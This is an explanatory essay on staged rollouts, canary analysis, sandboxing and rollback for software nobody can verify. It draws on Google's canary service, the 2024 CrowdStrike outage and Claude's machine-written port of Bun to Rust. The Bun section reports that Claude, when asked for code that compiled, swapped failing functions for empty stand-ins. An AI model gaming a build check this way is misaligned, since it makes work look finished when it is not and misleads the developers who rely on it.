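# Staged rollout, sandboxed trials and rollback for AI outputs that nobody can verify

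## What it means to limit damage instead of verifying

Staged rollout, sandboxed trials and rollback are ways to put something into use when nobody can establish beforehand that it works. Engineers developed them for software written by people, because some defects get past any amount of testing. AI systems have made the problem more common, since a team can now get a program within days that works in every test but that nobody can read through. In threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a developer describes a week in which a feature that had looked simple grew to 50,000 lines of AI-generated code that seemed to work. That would have been enough for a side project, but the developer thought the risk of an outage in a production system was too big to skip reading the code, and found it much harder to review than the same amount of code written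 by a person.

Such a program is an artifact, meaning something that an AI system produces for people to use. Chip designs, plans and trained models are artifacts too. Verifying an artifact means establishing before anyone uses it, by reading, proof or exhaustive checking, that it does what it should. Passing a set of tests establishes much less. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and no test suite can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, says that passing a test doesn't necessarily prove a system is reliable, though failing one generally proves it is unreliable.

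Some engineers would rather improve the tests than find another approach. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) argues that AI-written code can stay a black box if the tests compare its results with a ground truth that the code's author cannot fake. Two 2025 works it cites give reason to doubt that reading the code is enough. According to one, 75% of professional developers read every line of AI-generated code, though on unfamiliar tasks they tended to watch the output instead. According to the other, 36% of practitioners who generate code with AI skip quality assurance altogether. Strict tests work well where a ground truth exists, but elsewhere they cover only what somebody thought to test. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of the literature on building software by prompting an AI system, includes among the known limits of testing pipelines cases where functional tests passed but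 security problems remained in the code.

*Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that if people can no longer reason about every line, safety has to come from the system around the code instead of the code itself. Engineers then assume that some flaws will get through, and try to limit how far each one spreads and how long it lasts. There is still little evidence that this works for AI-written code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* counts 38 evaluations of safeguards, of which 22 concern testing pipelines, 15 human review and one sandboxing. Most of what engineers know about these practices comes from running software that people wrote and could have read with effort.

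### The four practices

A canary release, named after the birds miners carried to detect toxic gas, gives a new version to a small group of users while everyone else stays on the old one as a control. It is the first stage of a staged rollout, in which the share of users grows step by step and somebody decides between steps whether to continue. Both groups run at the same time under the same conditions, so a difference between them suggests that the new version is the cause. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that a before-and-after comparison around a Monday release may instead compare weekday users with weekend users. Spotify's *Canary release* puts the usual size at 1% of traffic or less, which is enough to look for crashes, error spikes and slow responses but not subtle effects.

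A pilot trial puts an artifact into limited real use to find out how it would behave in general use. A supermarket chain that installs self-checkout in one branch for three months learns whether the machines crash, whether queues get shorter and how much stock goes missing. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes how software companies do something similar when they release first to their own employees, to one region or to one brand. The boundary between a pilot trial and a canary release is blurry, but they differ mainly in how long they last. A canary release should finish within minutes or hours, while a pilot trial has to last long enough for people to use the artifact as they normally would.

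A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts what a running artifact can reach or change. It works like an empty car park for a learner driver, who can stall the engine or hit a cone there without hurting anyone. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes an untrusted application that runs with only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to files or the network. As long as these restrictions hold, nobody needs to know what the code will attempt in order to limit the damage it can do.

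Rollback means returning to the previous version and, where possible, to the previous state of the data. Saving a copy of a document before editing it makes a rollback possible. On a web service, it can be as simple as sending users back to the old version, which is still running. Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, recommends reverting first and repairing later, because users get a working service back much faster than if they wait for a patch. Being able to restore service before finding the root cause is a large advantage when nobody understands the artifact, since the search may take very long.

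### Estimating the damage

A short formula shows what these practices save. When a flawed release goes out, the damage D is roughly

D = h × N × f × (detection time + reversal time) + I

where h is the harm per exposed user per hour, N is the population of users, f is the share of them exposed, and I is the harm that nobody can undo. Detection time runs from the release of the flaw to the moment someone recognizes the harm and its cause (which need be no more precise than "the new version"). Reversal time runs from there until the old version is back.

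If a service has 10 million users and a flaw costs each exposed user one cent an hour, the flaw does $100,000 of harm an hour at full release. If the team needs two hours to detect it and one to revert it, and I is zero, the total damage is $300,000 at full release and $3,000 at a 1% release. To limit the damage to $3,000 at full release, the team would have to detect and revert the flaw within 108 seconds.

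Reliability engineers at Google use a closely related formula. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown estimates the yearly loss from a risk, in minutes of lost service, as the sum of the time to detect and the time to repair, multiplied by the number of incidents a year and the share of users affected. For a single bad release, the yearly frequency drops out, and h and N convert minutes into money. Brown's version has no counterpart to the term I. Google likewise concedes in a footnote that its canary arithmetic covers availability but not incidents such as a data leak.

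*The Calculus of Service Availability*, also by Google engineers, lists three ways to make a service more dependable: have fewer outages, keep each one smaller, and end each one sooner. Verification reduces the number of outages, while the practices described above reduce their size and length, which a team can do without knowing how the code works. These practices don't change the odds of a failure, a point Brooker (2022) makes about incremental deployment in general in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, a personal essay. They shrink the blast radius, meaning everything that one failure can damage before someone stops it.

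The formula gives a rough estimate. Brown warns that its inputs are usually guesses and asks only that they be within an order of magnitude of correct. The formula also treats h as constant, which suits most bugs but not all. Code that is simply broken fails in proportion to traffic. But Google describes faults in which one user's request randomly damages data that a later user's request reads. Failures from these faults grow faster than traffic, so three hours of such a fault can do far more than three times the damage of the first hour.

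### Four conditions

The $3,000 in the example depends on some assumptions about the world, and the terms of the formula show where they lie.

**The harm must show in time.** Suppose the team runs the 1% release for one hour, sees nothing wrong, and goes to full release. The flaw still takes two hours to detect and one more to revert. The damage is now $1,000 for the first hour and $200,000 for the next two, about two thirds of what a release without any canary would have cost. A staged rollout therefore needs pauses longer than the detection time, but nobody knows how long a flaw they haven't found yet will take to detect. Brooker says the whole approach rests on a hidden assumption that waiting will catch a significant proportion of problems, and gives as a counterexample a long outage at the games company Roblox that a long-dormant design issue set off. Such a flaw, called a latent defect,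 has no visible effect until particular conditions occur.

Waiting longer helps only if the new version is used under conditions that would expose its defects. If nobody uses it, a week without failures is no evidence that it works, and a defect that appears under heavy load will not appear at night, when traffic is light. A smaller canary also exposes fewer users, so there are fewer failures to notice. The wait has to fit the pace of releases, too. Google points out that a team that releases daily cannot run week-long canaries one at a time, and the problem gets worse when an AI system can deliver the next version the same afternoon.

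**The trial must resemble full use.** A canary measures h only on the people and machines in the canary. If the flaw harms only users elsewhere, the team measures zero, continues the rollout and pays the full $300,000. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes two changes in Amazon's cloud business that passed every test and then failed in production. In the first case, each service in the test environment had a single server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side as they do during a real rollout. In the second, the test environment had several servers, but the team updated them all at once to save time, so the two versions again never ran together.

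This condition is hardest to meet in a sandbox, because the isolation that makes a sandbox safe also makes it unlike the world. Google mentions billing systems, where artificial test traffic might lead to real charges on customers' credit cards. If the team blocks the calls that lead to those charges, it no longer tests the code that makes them. Realistic data is a partial remedy. For software that advises doctors, eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox*, a US government glossary entry, calls for enough of it to mimic the clinical system. Another partial remedy is to copy live requests to the new version and discard its answers, but the new version can still interfere with the live one, for instance when both use the same cache.

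**The change must be reversible.** Otherwise the harm ends up in I, which a small release may not reduce. Suppose the flaw in the example also leaks a customer database, at a cost of $1 million, and a single faulty server can leak all of it. The 1% release now costs $1,003,000 and the full release $1,300,000, so the small release saves only 23%, whereas without the leak it was a hundred times cheaper. (If each exposed user loses only their own data, I shrinks along with f and the canary keeps its value.) Brooker points out that in systems that store data, going back to the old code does not repair data that a release has corrupted, lost or leaked.

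Less dramatic changes can also make rollback impossible. In an example from AWS, a new version starts compressing the data it saves, and the old version cannot read the compressed data. Engineers can often keep rollback possible by splitting the change into two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second, usually released a few days later, writes the new format. This requires someone to know that the format will change, and a team that has not read its program may not know. Such a team can still test the rollback before release. AWS installs each new version on half of a test fleet, then on all of it, and then rolls it back, watching for errors throughout. It does this partly because subtle incompatibilities are hard to find even by reading the code.

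**Failures must not be shared.** The factor f equals 1% only if the harm stays with the exposed 1%. A canary and its control often use the same databases and networks, so a bad canary can harm the control too. The damage is then greater than the team planned for, and the comparison can miss the problem because both groups look equally bad. Similarly, rollback doesn't remove a flaw that the old version also contains.

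The condition applies to backups of every kind. Brooker considers a machine that is down for one month a year and so available about 92% of the time. Two such machines, either of which can carry the load, give 99.3% availability if they fail independently, but still only 92% if they fail together. He counts software deployments among the main causes of failing together, because a deployment can reach every machine at once. A common-mode flaw is a single flaw present in many artifacts, which makes them fail on the same inputs or at the same time. Programs from one AI system could plausibly share such flaws, in which case a team that keeps one as a backup for another is less safe than it believes.

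Understanding the artifact would relax all four conditions. An engineer who has found the line that mishandles leap years does not have to wait for 29 February to see it fail. Someone who knows which inputs the code treats specially can try those without a faithful copy of the world. Someone who knows what the program writes, and where, can prepare in advance to undo it, and someone who knows what two programs have in common can avoid relying on both. Without that understanding, all four conditions have to hold, and people have to check them without knowing how the artifact works inside. The cases from software, chip design, biology and industrial control test the conditions one by one.

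## Google's canary releases and the CrowdStrike update of 2024

Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's live systems every day by automatically comparing the canary with the control. It does not examine the code, which makes it a useful model for releasing programs that nobody has read. The update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers on 19 July 2024 had no canary stage, and it crashed about 8.5 million computers.

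### How CAS reaches a verdict

Davidovič and Beyer explain in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) that a separate program called the rollout tool makes all the changes, and CAS only observes. The tool first installs the new version on a small part of the service, which becomes the canary. It may run a few basic health checks, such as waiting until a restarted server can take requests. Then it sends CAS a request that lists the canary, the control and the period over which to compare them. A request can contain several pairs of canary and control. For instance, if a new front end might disturb the back end behind it, CAS can also compare the back end that serves the canary with one that serves everybody else.

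For each pair, CAS runs a set of checks. Each takes one metric, such as the crash rate or the share of requests that end in an error, fetches its values over time for both groups, and applies a statistical test that gives a pass or a fail. Some checks use Student's t-test, which estimates whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain. A team might set such a check to fail if the metric has risen by more than 5%. Others use rules of thumb that imitate how an engineer would compare two graphs. All the checks look for signs that the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, but none establishes that either group is healthy.

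A single failed check fails the whole evaluation. CAS needs at least five minutes of data and returns PASS or FAIL within a few minutes of the end of that period. It gives no confidence score, because the rollout tool would need rules for what to do at each score. The tool continues the rollout after a PASS, and after a FAIL it can either return to the old version automatically or pause and alert a person.

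Google did not want every team to need statistical training to decide how large a difference is too large. CAS therefore records how often each test failed in similar past releases and disregards failures that this record predicts. A metric that always jumps during a release soon stops blocking releases. But if a team keeps retrying a dangerous version, CAS eventually treats its failures as normal. Where CAS has no past data, it uses its most lenient setting, which is an awkward default for a newly generated program that nobody understands. People can also overrule CAS, and Davidovič and Beyer mention incidents in which users disregarded a failed canary and pushed a broken release.

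### A fresh copy of the old version

Servers already running the old version can be a misleading control because they differ from the canary in age as well as in code. A server that has run for weeks keeps frequently requested data in its cache and answers quickly, while a new one starts with an empty cache and is slow at first. The canary would therefore look worse even if its code were identical. The bias can also favor the canary. If the new version slowly leaks memory, it may still use less than an old server whose memory has been filling up for weeks.

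*Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for Spinnaker, an open-source release system that Netflix and Google built, therefore recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary. The copy should be the same size as the canary and receive the same type and amount of traffic, so that only the version and its settings differ. CAS instead draws the control from the rest of the running service, and its record of past releases distinguishes recently restarted processes from others.

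A team can also test the comparison itself. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley suggest running the same version as both canary and control, which should always pass, and then running a deliberately broken version as the canary, which should fail. Neither test requires understanding how the program works.

### Size, duration and metrics

In an example from Google, a new version fails 20% of its requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate of the whole service is then only 1%, which an engineer might mistake for noise, so monitoring has to count errors separately for canary and control. A larger canary gives a clearer signal and averages out differences between machines, such as one being on an overloaded part of the network, but it harms more users if the version is bad.

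A longer canary collects more data but delays the next release. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per metric and suggests starting with three runs of an hour each. Google strongly advises against running two canaries at once, because each can distort the other's measurements. A team that releases 20 times a day, around the clock, can therefore run each canary for at most 72 minutes.

The choice of metrics affects how much time and traffic the canary needs. Failed requests show up almost immediately, while queue length may need a longer or larger canary to give a clear signal. The measuring window also has to fit within the canary period. An errors-per-hour figure read during a 30-minute canary includes errors from before the canary began, so an unrelated incident can make a good release fail.

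Adding metrics doesn't necessarily help. If each check independently raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and a single failure blocks the release, then three checks block a good release 14% of the time and 20 checks block it 64% of the time. Operators who see too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Google recommends perhaps a dozen metrics at most, chosen for how closely they track problems that users would notice. Processor load is a poor choice because it can rise without harming anybody. Spinnaker combines metrics into groups and computes a score, which creates the opposite problem. One bad result in a large group can have little effect on the score, unless the team has marked that metric as critical.

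Google handles these trade-offs by using several stages. The first is small and relies on unmistakable signs such as crashes, and later stages use larger groups and subtler metrics. Someone still has to know what a healthy service looks like, and Davidovič and Beyer found good health metrics surprisingly rare. A canary release of any size will miss harm that no metric measures, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

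### How much canaries prevent

Waze, the navigation app owned by Google, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich of Waze and Chamley of Google Cloud report this estimate in an article that promotes Spinnaker, but they give no calculation for it.

Davidovič and Beyer write that CAS has likely prevented hundreds of outages at Google serious enough to need a written investigation, and that teams that don't use it have noticeably more of them. That comparison is weak, since careful teams may be more likely to adopt CAS. The developers considered letting some failed canaries through to measure the consequences, but they expected no clear result because the size of an outage depends on so many other things. They chose instead to study large outages that CAS had missed and work out which extra feature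 would have caught each one.

I would trust the direction of these claims more than their size.

Even by Waze's favourable estimate, three quarters of incidents would still happen, some of them because of faults too rare to appear in a canary release.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose a fault makes each request fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

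P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

P reaches 95% when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so the canary needs about 3/p requests. The table applies this to a canary that handles 10,000 requests an hour.

| Share of requests that fail | Time for a 95% chance of one failure | Chance of a failure in the first hour |
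|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 minutes | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 hours | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 hours | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.5 days | 1% |

If a canary receives 10,000 requests an hour, a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 requests first appears after ten hours on average, but a team that wants to be 95% sure of seeing it has to wait 30 hours. If 10,000 requests succeed without a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. On a service with a million requests an hour, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean almost 300 failures an hour after full release.

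A larger canary reveals a rare fault sooner, but about the same number of requests fail before detection. If the whole service handles a million requests an hour, a full release reaches 300,000 requests in 18 minutes and the 1% canary reaches that many in 30 hours, and about three of them fail in either case. In the damage formula, the detection time grows as the exposed share f shrinks, and the two cancel out. The small canary still reduces the harm during rollback. If returning to the old version takes an hour, ten more requests fail at full release, compared with an average of 0.1 in the canary.

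The 3/p rule is optimistic because it assumes that someone will recognize the fault from a single failure. Most services already have some errors. If 1 in 1,000 requests already fails and the new version adds 1 failure in 100,000, the team has to detect a rise from 100 failures per 100,000 requests to 101. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, that takes roughly 110 million canary requests even against a very large control group, or about 15 months at 10,000 an hour. An error of a new and distinctive kind would be noticed much sooner. The rule also assumes that p is the same in the canary as in general use, which is false for defects that appear only at scale.

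Life-critical software must fail so rarely that measuring its failure rate by testing is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years.

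Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to shorten the wait. Testers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, removing six bugs brought one program's failure rate below 1 in 1,000 inputs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Testers could also feed in inputs faster than they arrive in real use. This helps with a system that receives one input a month, but flight control software handles ten or more a second and usually needs most of its computing power to keep up.

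*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly concludes that requirements for critical software often exceed what engineers can achieve, and even more often exceed what they can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the paper grew out of discussions about requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. A program might meet such a requirement even if nobody could show it by testing.

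A mass deployment to ten million computers accumulates 10 billion hours of running time in about six weeks. But by then all ten million users have been exposed, so the evidence comes too late to protect them. A canary can rule out common faults before general release, but it provides almost no evidence about very rare ones.

### The CrowdStrike update

When a fault affects nearly every machine, p is close to 1 and a few machines are enough to expose it. CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 contained such a fault, and the company sent it to all its customers' Windows machines without trying it on a few first.

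CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the part that runs on each computer, works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can start before ordinary programs and block what they do. The drawback, according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), is that kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary application, so if it crashes, the whole computer crashes.

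CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everybody. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files called Rapid Response Content contain patterns of suspicious behaviour. They skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond to new threats quickly. The review stresses that such files are configuration data and not code. CrowdStrike relied on an automatic validator, a stress test from March and the fact that earlier files of the same type had worked.

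Treating data as safer than code was a mistake, because data can determine which parts of the code run. Google's CAS evaluates changes to settings and data sets as well as new programs. Google traces most of its incidents to releases of new programs or new settings.

The flaw had been on customers' machines for months. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February, introduced a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard accepts any value and the sensor therefore did not check that field. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, and so did the first patterns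 that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed it. The definition was the validator's test oracle, the standard for judging whether an output is right, but it didn't match the code on customers' machines. The sensor on those machines tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, but the sensor didn't have one. Microsoft confirmed the cause from crash reports sent in by its users.

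CrowdStrike had released version 7.11 in stages, but that rollout could hardly have caught the flaw. For almost five months p was zero, because no file made the sensor read the missing field. On 19 July a new file did, and p jumped to nearly 1, so that file needed its own canary release.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that were online in that period and running version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor could receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organizations that run critical services, including airlines.

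Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the ones that had. These went into reboot loops, as TechTarget reports in *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The remedy was to start the computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. People had to do this on each computer separately unless their administrators found a way to automate it, as TechRadar notes in *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the number of Windows sensors online at more than 97% of its earlier level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, a difference within the normal weekly variation. Detecting the fault took at most 78 minutes, but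 reversing it took days for many machines.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had started with its own computers, as it did with new code, perhaps no customer would have noticed. To detect the failure, though, the company would have needed to watch for groups of machines that suddenly stopped sending data, because a computer stuck in a reboot loop may be unable to report an error.

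CrowdStrike has since introduced such stages. New patterns go to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, which the company calls rings. After each step it waits and collects data on how the machines are running, and it rolls the pattern back if it finds a problem. Customers can also decide when and where they receive these files. CrowdStrike also addressed the flaw directly. The sensor now checks the length of the list, and the automated tests try a specific value in every field.

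When a security company stages an update, the machines in the last ring wait longest for protection against a new attack. In this case the delay would probably have done little harm, since the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The first rings can also be small and fast and still catch a fault this severe. By the 3/p rule, 300 machines give a 95% chance of exposing a flaw that crashes one machine in a hundred.

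## The machine-written port of Bun

People wrote the software in the Google and CrowdStrike cases. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, had the AI model Claude translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code into another programming language in 11 days. The resulting change was about a million lines long, and nobody had read all of it when it became Bun's official code. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs the packages a project depends on, bundles the project's files and runs its tests. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, runs on it.

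Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025. The main account of the port is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Sumner, who works at Anthropic and used one of its models before its public release. He has an interest in the port's success, but Bun's code and bug reports are public, so outsiders can check parts of his account.

The old code was in Zig, a language in which programmers must write the code that releases unneeded memory. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes and adds most of the cleanup code itself. Sumner estimates that a translation by hand would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code, and that they could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time. Claude's work up to the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

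One person would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read the result at an assumed 500 lines an hour. Sumner says he read a lot of it side by side with the original. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (2026), an outside analysis by michaellady, found no approving review by a person. michaellady produced it with AI research agents two days after the merge, so its details deserve some caution.

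### What stood in for reading

Sumner wanted a literal translation with the same structure as the original, so that anyone could compare the two file by file. He and Claude spent about three hours working out rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Claude also went through the data structures and recorded which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory. Claude then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, so a bad rule in the guide would have spoiled only those three. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others checked it against the Zig file and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections.

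The trial did not reveal what would go wrong at full scale. About two minutes into the full run, Claude instances that shared one copy of the code began to undo each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that did not compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the instructions and let Claude redo the code.

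Reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory error in new code that compiled and looked plausible. The code used a library to close a connection, which the library does a moment after the call. Rust would already have freed the connection's memory by then, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. Reviewers that run on the same model as the writer may still miss the same kinds of errors.

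Once Claude had worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, the tests could begin. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and checks what Bun does when it runs, so it works on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Some tests start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, so Sumner ran them in a sandbox that limited memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

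When the tests first ran on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were actually running, tried some commands by hand, then merged the code. He writes that he was then confident enough to commit to the Rust version but not to release it.

Accounts differ on whether the tests stayed the same throughout. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade press article, reports critics' claim that the developers adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that he skipped or deleted none, which does not rule out changes. michaellady lists several changes from the last 48 hours before the merge, including new limits in tests of deeply nested configuration files. That change, at least, has a harmless explanation. One of these tests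 required an error message at 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version could not go that deep. The Rust version needs less memory per level and could read the file, so it failed the test even though it worked better. Somebody has to judge whether each change to a test is harmless, and a wrong judgment can hide a bug.

### Two of the 19 regressions

By 8 July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust version. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

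One of them involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something the programmer takes for granted is true. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the expression inside it in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in the debug builds that developers use. The compiler removes it, with everything inside it, from the release builds that users get. One such expression in Bun called `insert_stale`, which adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a web page after an edit. The call was missing from release builds, so these updates broke for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

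Debug builds worked, so only a test that ran a release build, with React, in the situation where the missing call matters could have caught this bug, and evidently there was none. Comparing the two files was little help because the Rust line looked like a faithful copy. The bug came to light as an error message in affected projects. GitHub, which hosts Bun's code, numbers its entries in order, and the number Sumner gives for this bug is lower than those of fixes merged by 16 May. So somebody had filed it within about two days of the merge.

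The other regression concerned the part of Bun that finds the files a program imports. It keeps long filenames in a list that grows by adding blocks. In the Zig version a block held 2,048 names. Claude had put in 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, and none did. The limits that Sumner reports fit a first list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 blocks:

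Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects reached the lower limit set by the placeholder and triggered an older bug that Claude had carried over from the Zig code. When the last block was full, the code tried to use one more position than the list of blocks had. The Rust version checked for this and crashed. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version did not check and would have overwritten other memory without warning, but apparently nobody had ever come near the 8.4 million names needed to trigger the bug there.

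A test would have needed more than 270,000 long filenames to find this bug, and nobody had a reason to write such a test while the limit was 8.4 million. A search for unfinished work might have found it. michaellady reports that the port had a standard marker for postponed work and that none remained at the merge, but the placeholder was noted only in an ordinary comment. Judging by its GitHub number, somebody filed the bug between 16 May and 2 June, up to 19 days after the merge. A canary release would have found it only if a very large project had taken part.

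Sumner weighs the 19 regressions against 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. The fixed bugs range from crashes to help text in the wrong color. One of the worst leaked about 3 MB every time a program used Bun to bundle its files. After bundling a project 2,000 times, the Zig version occupied 6.7 GB of memory and the Rust version 0.6 GB. The two bug counts are hard to compare because the 128 had been in the old version for some time, while the 19 are only those found within eight weeks of the merge, when few people had used the Rust version for anything but Claude Code. Some of the improvements also came from the team's later work rather than the translation.

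### From the merge to the stable release

After the merge, Bun offered the Rust version through its canary channel, which lets anyone install the newest unreleased build with a single command. Unlike in a canary release at Google, users choose to take part and there is no control group. The project learns of faults from user reports and from crash reports that Bun sends automatically. One such report led to *Fix panic converting over-long Windows paths to UTF-16* (2026) by robobun, Bun's automated contributor. The bug had already been reported in an earlier version.

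Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a software developer, looked inside his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files and the Bun version number 1.4.0, although the latest stable release was 1.3.14. He concluded that the unreleased version was running on millions of devices.

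Claude Code gives the port a lot of exposure, but of a narrow kind, because every copy uses much the same parts of Bun. The bug in the development server would presumably never have shown up there, since Claude Code doesn't need to update a web page after each edit. Use by other companies adds variety. Prisma, which hosts applications, had struggled with memory leaks and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. Its engineers tested the Rust version on these failures, found that it handled them, and launched a public beta on it.

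Users waited longer than usual for a stable release. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 11 weeks since the last one as of 27 July. Bun had not previously gone a month without a release since a six-week gap in 2022. The number of robobun's proposed changes awaiting a decision had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood, who is skeptical of such projects, suspects that much of the cost came after the merge and so isn't included in the $165,000. He estimates that the total would approach $800,000 if Anthropic kept spending $10,000 a day, but the daily figure is his guess.

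Claude had written the code in 11 days, but the team took 98 days after the merge to release it to everyone in the stable version 1.4, on 20 August. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026) by jarred, ciro and colleagues, claims over 2,900 fixed issues, but it covers everything since version 1.3.0, including releases still written in Zig. It also reports that Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, which it attributes to changes in memory management and not to the new language. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) by jarred followed on 4 September with another 202 fixes. One corrected an insecure default in how Bun checks a server's identity, but the release notes do not trace it to the port.

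Security problems had appeared much earlier. Within two days of the merge, according to michaellady, the team merged fixes prompted by 36 security findings. It had dropped three other fixes that a tool had applied automatically, two of which introduced new memory errors and one of which didn't close the intended security hole. It is unclear how many of the 36 problems the Zig version already had. Sumner reports 11 rounds of automated security review by July. The team also runs a fuzzer, a program that feeds the code huge numbers of generated inputs and detects crashes. It had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

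Rust's guarantees are weaker in Bun than in most Rust programs. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer has to ensure some of what the compiler otherwise enforces. A mistake there can affect code outside the block. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes such a case, reported in mid-May, in which a function that ordinary code could call returned references to memory no longer in use. The team now runs Miri, a tool that detects such errors, on a growing part of the code. But according to Rust's documentation, Miri checks only the runs it observes and cannot show that code is free of these errors in general.

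### The old version as test oracle

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million unreviewed lines when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. He created Zig and had long been unhappy with how Bun's developers used it, so he is not neutral. He also disputes Sumner's claim that the team fuzzed the Zig version, saying the developers told him they fuzzed nothing.

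A partial answer to his question is that a port is acceptable if it is no worse than the version it replaces, which users had already accepted with its bugs. If the tests missed a bug in the Zig code and Claude copied it, users are usually no worse off, although the filename bug shows that a copied flaw can become more dangerous in new surroundings. But Kelley is right about new bugs in behavior that no test covers, because the regressions got through even though the full suite passed before the merge.

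A team can run the old and new versions of a program on the same input and compare the results. The old version then serves as a test oracle, even for inputs that nobody wrote a test for. michaellady reports that the port relied on the existing tests and did not compare the two builds directly, and recommends comparing them next time.

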